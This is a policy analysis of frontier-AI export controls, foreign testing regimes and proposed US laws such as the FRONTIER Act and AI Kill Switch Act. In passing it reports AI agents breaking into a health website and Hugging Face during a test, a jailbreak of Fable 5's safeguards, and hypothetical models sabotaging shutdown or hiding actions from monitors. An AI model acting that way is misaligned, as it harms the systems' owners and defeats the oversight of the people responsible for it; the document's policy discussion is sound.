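| Who wants access? | (a) No control | (b) Control on weights only | (c) Letter like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
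| Indian engineer handling the weights | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Munich insurer using the model online | No licence | No licence | Licence, if remote access is an export |
| German carmaker receiving a copy | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| AISI testing the model online | No licence | No licence | Licence, if remote access is an export |
| AISI receiving a copy | No licence | Licence | Licence |

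Without an export control, nobody needs a licence, so a favourable evaluation has no effect on licensing. It could still make officials less likely to send a letter or ask the developer to delay the release. It could also help AISI if the White House again asks British testers to wait until American testers have finished.

When a control covers weights, good safeguards help very little, because the carmaker could remove them from its copy. Capability tests are more useful. If they showed that the model could do nothing dangerous that a published model couldn't already do, BIS would have little reason to refuse a licence. The carmaker could also ask an outside expert to check whether thieves could steal the weights from its servers. Neither the tests nor the security check would help the Indian engineer unless BIS granted a licence or made an exception.

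Under a letter like the one in June, a favourable safeguard evaluation should help the insurer most, because the insurer can reach the model only through the developer's filters. But even with that result, the insurer would still need a licence from BIS unless the Commerce Secretary changed the letter. AISI might need a licence just to run the tests that could persuade the Secretary. CAISI would not need one, because it is part of the US government.

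## What controls and tests do other governments apply?

The European Union, the United Kingdom, China and Australia could all restrict exports of an AI model's weights in some circumstances. As of early December 2026, none of them appears to have an entry for frontier model weights in force on its control list, though China has proposed one. They differ more in how they test models at home.

| | Exports of weights | Online use by foreigners | Tests at home |
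|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No entry, but a member state can require a licence on public security grounds | Unclear | The European Commission can demand access to the most powerful models on the EU market |
| UK | No entry, but officials can require a licence for certain military uses | Probably outside the controls | AISI tests by agreement |
| China | Licence proposed, registration already required | Outside the proposed controls | Compulsory assessment of public chatbots, mainly of their content |
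| Australia | No entry | Probably outside the controls | Compulsory independent evaluation proposed |

### The EU can insist on a test

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a common control list, but member states issue the licences. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item to protect public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some of ASML's chipmaking machines. France could presumably require one for model weights from the Paris company Mistral. According to National Law Review, Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that people consistently describe as near the frontier.

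The EU's dual-use regulation defines exporting to include making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. A court might interpret that broadly enough to cover using a model online, but a customer who only sends prompts never obtains the software. The EU also has no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so an Indian engineer could probably work on Mistral's weights in Paris without a licence even if France controlled their export.

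The EU's AI Act sets the testing rules for any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 US rule. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, including by trying to break its safeguards, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

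CAISI has no powers comparable to the AI Office's, but those powers apply only if the developer offers the model in Europe. If a US order kept foreigners from using a model before its European launch, the AI Office would have no right to test it. Under the act, a developer must notify the Commission about a model above the threshold but, unlike in a licensing system, doesn't have to wait for approval.

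### Britain relies on agreement

The UK's control list has no entry for AI models, although ministers could add one without a new act of Parliament. Officials can already require a licence for an unlisted item because of certain military uses or a link to weapons of mass destruction. A British control on model weights could matter a great deal because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

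AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. The White House's September request to make AISI wait showed that this cooperation can depend on the US government. A British law could require developers that want to sell in the UK to share their models, but the US government could still refuse to let them do so early.

### China drafts its own rule for weights

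On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. China would prohibit the export of 6 and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

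One entry would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, such as its weights, source code and architecture. It would apply to a model that meets any of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
3. It ranks in the global top 10 on certain measures.

The first test would make little difference for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, pass the second test, and ChinaTalk expects several other developers to reach 2 trillion parameters with their next releases. A developer could avoid this test by keeping its model just below that size. The results of the third test are much harder to predict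 because its measures range from overall performance to how often people use the model, and the ministries don't name a ranking body.

The draft is clearer about remote access than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in June. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), foreigners could use a restricted model through an API or an app without triggering the controls, but installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. A bank in Lyon could therefore send prompts to a restricted model in China, but the model's developer would need a licence to put a copy on the bank's own servers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a developer running the model on its own overseas servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

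China's draft controls would exempt models that are already public, much as US controls do. But an American developer can generally publish its own weights without an export licence, whereas a Chinese developer would need an automatic licence for a restricted model. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, says such exports could go ahead once the developer registers them. The draft therefore wouldn't ban open-weight releases, but it would give officials advance notice and a procedure they could later tighten.

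Registration has been compulsory since 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed open-weight releases and overseas licensing deals, according to a state broadcaster's report cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests the procedure is not yet a serious obstacle, although state media would have less reason to publicise a refusal.

Unlike the 2025 US rule, the draft also regulates a model according to its training data. China would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive category, and require licences for many of those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that these restrictions could apply even if the data never leaves China.

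When the United States first controlled model weights, in January 2025, China's commerce ministry called the American rules on chips and model parameters a misuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). China's own draft now uses the same threshold as the American rules, 10^26 operations.

A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to complete a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator. Under official guidance from 2024, companies should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The questions cover banned political content, discrimination and privacy, among other subjects. This is a kind of safeguard evaluation, but a chatbot could pass it and still be very good at hacking.

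### Australia promises compulsory evaluation

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

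The Australian government has not published a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier AI company. It also has not explained how evaluators would get access to a company's confidential models. A developer that disliked the terms could refuse to offer its best model in Australia, and would lose much less than it would by leaving the EU market.

The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. A government review of the incident recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use information against the company that volunteered it. Such protections could make developers less afraid to report flaws. The government accepted the recommendation but did not mention the protections when it announced the new duties.

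Australia's export law is closer to the American one. Since 2024 it has required permits for supplying controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia, with exceptions for citizens of many friendly countries. But Australia's control list has no entry for AI models either.

### Why is there no entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement?

The Australian, British and EU lists draw heavily on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China. Members add items by consensus, and each government then decides how to apply the lists in its own law. The American entries on intrusion software came from a Wassenaar decision in 2013.

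Russia can therefore veto an entry for AI models, but its veto doesn't fully explain why there isn't one. When Russia's membership made new agreements difficult after 2022, several other members adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. They could do the same for model weights if they agreed among themselves.

Frontier models also fit poorly with Wassenaar's criteria for choosing which dual-use items to control. Members consider whether countries outside the arrangement can supply the item, and China supplies capable models that anyone can download. They consider whether governments can control its export effectively, but model weights are files, which are easy to copy once someone has them. They also consider whether governments can describe the item clearly and objectively. The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to how dangerous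 a model is, and hacking scores depend on the test set-up.

The timetable is another problem. Members normally revise the lists once a year, and national governments then need time to change their own rules. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, then by the time an entry describing today's frontier takes effect, it could cover models that foreigners can already download.

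### What does a control lose when allies don't match it?

Export controls that other countries don't match usually fail because customers buy from those countries instead. For AI models, the alternative supplier is mostly China, since American allies have few frontier developers. Even if every ally copied a US control, a foreign company could still download the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

Allied help matters more for enforcement. Suppose an American developer lawfully sends its weights to a German carmaker, which forwards them to a company in a third country without the required US licence. The United States would treat this as an illegal reexport, but German prosecutors might have no German offence to investigate. American officials could fine the carmaker or put it on the Entity List, but without German help they would find it harder to seize the copy or question witnesses.

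A developer could also avoid a US control by training its next model in London or Paris, since BIS has repealed its rule on foreign-trained weights. Strict US rules could encourage some work to move abroad unless allies had similar controls.

Allies are more likely to match a control aimed at Chinese or Russian military intelligence than one aimed at all foreigners. The June order required the same licence for a French hospital as for a Russian company, so France had little reason to copy it.

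### How did allies respond to the June shutdown?

The day after Lutnick's first letter, the headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the shutdown a "wake-up call". G7 leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, a few days later. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", it would harm both American AI companies and the economies that build on their models, National Law Review reports.

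Macron makes a good point about the companies, since a bank that might lose a model overnight has a reason to pay for a second supplier, even if the second model is worse. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described the shutdown as another boost for Europe's campaign to depend less on foreign technology.

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would let allies use the restricted models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). But the trusted partners Lutnick approved the following week were all US institutions. Australia's banking regulator warned that the restrictions showed the risk of relying on foreign AI providers, as Maguire (2026) reports for MLex.

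Statements like these are easy to make. National Law Review lists funded programmes in the EU, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea to build computing centres or national models, but does not report that any began because of the June order. The EU had announced its "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, in February 2025. Allies may have become more willing to spend after June, but these programmes aren't evidence of that.

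The programmes also offer only partial independence. Most use Nvidia chips, and many build on American or Chinese open-weight models. For example, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is built on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Open weights are safer than a subscription because an export letter can't delete weights that a government has already downloaded, but they don't guarantee access to the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) notes that the Chinese draft creates the same uncertainty for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

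### Could allies recognise each other's tests?

Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's evaluation of a model instead of repeating it. If American, British and EU testers each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, a developer might wait 90 days, but a single test accepted by all three could reduce that to 30. CAISI and AISI have already published a joint assessment of Kimi K3.

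Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries already accept security certificates for ordinary computer products from one another's approved testing schemes. They generally do so only for fairly modest levels of scrutiny, and each government can still apply its own tests to products for national security use. Governments would want to keep that right for a frontier model that can attack critical infrastructure.

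Recognising other governments' tests also wouldn't replace export controls aimed at diversion, because testing a model doesn't show whether a customer is a front company. Defence trade offers a better precedent for that problem. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its arms trade with Australia and the UK from licensing after deciding that their export controls were comparable to its own. A similar exemption for AI models would probably require allies to control the weights they received, check who used them and accept a common evaluation.

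The governments would first have to agree on what to test. The NSA measures hacking ability, while the EU's AI Office has to consider a wider range of risks, including biological weapons and loss of control over a model, so it couldn't treat a good NSA result as proof that a developer had met all its duties under the AI Act. It might accept the result as evidence about hacking if it knew which version of the model the NSA had tested, how many attempts the model got and what score counted as dangerous.

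The NSA could show its secret benchmarks and threshold to British and Australian officials more easily than to most others, because the three countries already share much classified intelligence. Showing them to the AI Office would be harder because it serves 27 governments, some of which have much weaker intelligence ties with the United States. A first agreement might therefore cover only the United States, the UK and Australia, leaving out France and Germany, where many of the customers who lost access in June were based.

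## What would a lasting legal basis look like?

The US government now has two ways to hold back a frontier model: an export letter with a doubtful legal basis and a voluntary review with secret terms. It could replace them with a more lasting arrangement. BIS could publish an export control on models, and Congress could give BIS clear power over remote access. Congress could also let an agency or a judge stop a dangerous model inside the United States. Or federal officials could rely mainly on state laws and outside auditors.

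These options differ in what triggers action, who decides, what evidence the decision requires, how a developer can contest it, and whether Americans also lose access.

### A published export control

BIS could publish a control without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests in its article on Mondaq that BIS could list models under ECCN 0Y521 once it has identified the technical features it is concerned about. This temporary category is for items that officials want to control before they have written a permanent entry. The Y stands for the product group, so software would be listed as 0D521 and technology as 0E521. BIS would have to decide which of the two a model is, a question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left open in June.

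BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to use the category, and an entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. In 2020 BIS used the category for software that helps train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada.

The time limit suits AI models because an entry that describes the frontier in January may protect very little by December. The limit would force BIS to reconsider the entry rather than leave an old threshold in place as it did with ECCN 4E091.

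The main benefit would be that every developer could read the same entry before releasing a model. But BIS would still have to choose a threshold, and neither training compute nor hacking scores measure danger precisely.

A developer that disliked the entry could send comments, ask BIS to classify its model or apply for a licence. A lawsuit would be much less likely to succeed, because Congress exempted BIS's work under ECRA from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

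A control on weights also wouldn't affect subscribers, who never receive them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS regulate online use, but it would leave BIS to choose which models, countries and users to cover. If Congress passed only that bill, a letter like the one in June would be easier to defend, but companies would still have trouble predicting such letters.

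### Anthropic's draft bill

Export controls can't keep a dangerous model from an American criminal. The government would need a law covering domestic release to do that, and Anthropic has drafted one. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been showing the draft to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill under which the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the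 model.

The largest developers would also have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

Anthropic has an interest in these terms. It lost two products for 18 days because of a letter that no judge had reviewed, and it now proposes that a judge decide. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main House bill.

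Anthropic's interest in the draft isn't a good reason to dismiss it. The right to go to a judge is an ordinary protection, and Anthropic would also have to pay for the testing and evaluations. It had asked for some of these measures before its dispute with Lutnick. Quartz (2026) reports that on 10 June, two days before his first letter, Anthropic published a framework calling for mandatory independent testing and government power to block or delay dangerous releases.

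That framework listed a fourth danger, AI systems speeding up AI development. In press accounts of the draft, this danger is not among the grounds for blocking a model. If a model began rapidly improving its successors, the government might have to wait to block it until it threatened to cause one of the other three kinds of catastrophe.

The draft sets a demanding test. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by leading developers has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the judge would have to assess a future risk, and the published accounts don't specify how likely the harm must be. It is unclear whether the test would cover both a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion blackout and a near-certain theft of $1.1 billion.

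The draft also might not prevent another letter like the one in June. It reportedly bars every department except Commerce from suspending a model, but BIS is part of Commerce. A Commerce Secretary could also argue that requiring a licence for foreigners is not a suspension. To close this gap, Congress would have to mention export controls explicitly.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill would let the Commerce Secretary act before going to court. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power that works in stages:

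1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order restricting the model. It must state the reasons and what would end it, and it expires after 45 days.
3. To keep the restriction, the Secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding. This lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.

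The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions or the risk had passed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses nearly the same damage and casualty figures as Anthropic's draft, but it requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model to attack 1,000 hospitals separately and did $5 million of damage to each, the total would be $5 billion, yet the government might be unable to act because no single attack came close to $1 billion.

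The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts only particular people, uses or ways of accessing the model. For example, it could block help with advanced hacking but still allow ordinary coding. Under the bill, giving a third party access mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so a ban on deployment alone should let outside testers such as the UK's AISI continue their work.

The criteria have two weaknesses. First, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods that bear on the finding. This gives a Secretary who wants more freedom a reason not to publish any. Second, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

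Neither this bill nor Anthropic's draft, as reported, would require permission to release a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks no later than its release. The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would assess the developer at least every six months and refer any imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

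Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. The emergency power in the bill as introduced is of little use against a danger that is serious but not yet imminent.

### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), mainly addresses models that act on their own. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security secretary could order them to use it after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors. Unintended AI conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100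 million in economic damage would also qualify.

These figures are much lower than those in the other two proposals, but a regulator relying on them could act only after the deaths had occurred. The triggers based on a model's behaviour would allow earlier action. Any order would have to be proportionate to the danger.

Lieu cited Mythos and Fable as one reason for the bill, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). But the June jailbreak doesn't fit the reported triggers well, because Amazon's researchers deliberately got the model to find flaws. Even the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents began their attack during a test, using a model the company had not released.

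Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials probably could not use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. Requiring developers to build the controls could still help, because they could then act without waiting for an order.

### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won the November elections by a wide margin. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

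Both House bills were still in committee in late November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act that month and a floor vote in December. Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the session ends. If the bill doesn't pass, he will be in a better position to revive it because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

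In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. Anthropic reportedly wanted more public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. If that second-hand account is right, Anthropic's position on enforcement has already affected the Senate bill as well as the company's own draft.

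Democrats can't easily pass a strong law alone. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and 80,000 Hours notes that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. On present figures, that would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. President Trump hasn't said that he would veto these bills, but in September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for a slowdown and regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

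80,000 Hours thinks laws requiring kill switches and incident reporting might attract enough Republican support to pass. It also suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The funding would be a modest change, but any of these laws would work badly if the government had too few people to test the models.

### Can state laws supply the criteria?

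State laws could produce some of the evidence a federal export policy needs, though states can't run such a policy themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 lets frontier developers design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to learn about AI risks before writing more detailed rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

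The thresholds that developers publish may be the most useful material for federal officials. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe the hacking ability they consider dangerous, the Commerce Department can compare the descriptions and base a rule on what they share. Incident reports could then show whether the threshold was too high or too low. But a company that writes its own threshold has a reason to make it easy to comply with, so officials shouldn't simply copy what developers propose.

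Outside audits would help only if they assessed whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, because an auditor who checks only compliance may approve a company that followed a poor plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would get an annual compliance audit, and the independent verifiers would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate. Singer and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen its own evaluation and assessment system.

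Congress could also cut off this source of evidence. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws, but did not publish the new text. Under the revised version, a state could try a tougher audit, and Congress could adopt it nationally if it worked.

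The table compares the options as their authors have described them so far.

| Option | What triggers action? | Who decides? | On what evidence? | How can a developer contest it? | Who could lose access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published BIS control on weights | The model fits a published description | BIS, with the Defense and State Departments for a 0Y521 entry | Training compute, test scores or another published measure | Comments, a classification request or a licence application, with very limited court review | Foreigners who want the weights |
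| New power over remote access | BIS would choose | BIS | BIS would choose | Probably the same | Foreigners who use the model online |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A near-term risk of catastrophe | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Enough to persuade the judge | In court | Anyone |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A hearing, then court | Anyone |
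| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control or serious unintended harm | The Homeland Security secretary | A determination that a covered incident occurred | A request to the secretary | Anyone |
| State laws and audits | A breach of a disclosure or reporting duty | State officials and courts | The developer's reports and any audits | In state court | Usually nobody, since the main penalty is a fine |

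### How much discretion should officials have?

The best argument for discretion is that officials can't write rules for dangers they haven't imagined. In January 2025 BIS was worried about foreigners obtaining model weights. By June 2026 its main concern was what subscribers could make a model do. In July OpenAI's agents attacked a company without any customer's involvement. Criteria based on either of the first two problems would not have covered the third.

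Discretion also lets officials act quickly and keep their reasons secret. Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within about two days of release, and an official who believed the model was providing cyber weapons couldn't wait months for a new rule. Explaining the decision publicly might show attackers how to repeat the technique. If the evidence came from spying on a Chinese hacking group, the government could also lose its source by publishing it.

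With fixed criteria, developers would know the requirements in advance. Anthropic could have tested Fable 5 against a known standard in May and delayed the launch if the model failed. Fixed criteria would also make it easier to treat competitors equally. The House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment, according to Duncan (2026). OpenAI was then able to negotiate a limited launch for GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that were already on sale. Officials may have had good reasons for the difference, but without a standard nobody outside the government can check whether they did.

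Protection from political favour is at least as important. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) quotes lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore who say recent departures from the White House raise questions about whether a few personalities drive these decisions. They note that Amazon took its complaint to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. A company with a friend in the cabinet shouldn't have a better chance of stopping a competitor's product or keeping its own on sale. Criteria would also protect honest officials, who could point to a failed test if accused of retaliation.

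Criteria also have drawbacks. Thierer warns that companies may do only enough to meet the official standard, instead of competing to be safer. A developer could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold. Frequent updates to the standard would help with both problems but give developers less notice.

The arguments for discretion are strongest in the first few days of an emergency and much weaker after that. By the second month, officials should be able to write down what they know. Secrecy doesn't justify avoiding judicial review, because a judge can examine the evidence in private, as American courts already allow in some national security cases. A short emergency power followed by a reasoned decision therefore seems better than a fixed rule or open-ended discretion. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, though it would work better if it required the Commerce Department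 to publish its testing methods.

### What would have happened in June 2026?

A published BIS control on model weights would have done little about Amazon's discovery. Under such a control, Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to a French student in Boston, but Anthropic's foreign engineers might have needed a licence to repair the safeguards unless BIS exempted employees.

Clear power over remote access would have given Lutnick a much better legal basis for cutting off the student and a bank in Lyon. But he would still have had no good reason to treat them like Russian spies. Anthropic still could not have checked everyone's nationality in an evening, so Americans would probably have lost access too.

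Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass created a near-term risk of a catastrophe. It would probably have lost on the public evidence, since Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The administration claimed to know more, and the judge could have asked CAISI to test that claim. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so, so the delay could have been short. But if officials were right about the danger, Fable 5 would have stayed online while they made their case.

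Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have restricted both models first and defended the decision later. The dispute lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before his provisional order expired on day 45, and he might never have had to write a final finding. But he would still have had to explain the danger and say what Anthropic must do to end the restriction, which he did not do in his first letter.

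The two sides would then have argued about whether Fable 5 offered attackers anything new. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's comparison with other models on the market. But a separate exclusion for public information doesn't apply to information that people can get only from another foundation model. The government could cite that wording to argue that such help is still dangerous even if several chatbots offer it.

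Lutnick might also have avoided the FRONTIER Act had it been law. The bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but his letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. Unless Congress extended the bill to cover that risk, a future Secretary could still send an export letter and skip the hearing.

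The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied, because a person was directing the model. State officials could have asked whether Anthropic had followed its published safety plan, and their answer might have helped settle how serious the bypass was, but they could not have decided whether a bank in Lyon should keep its access.
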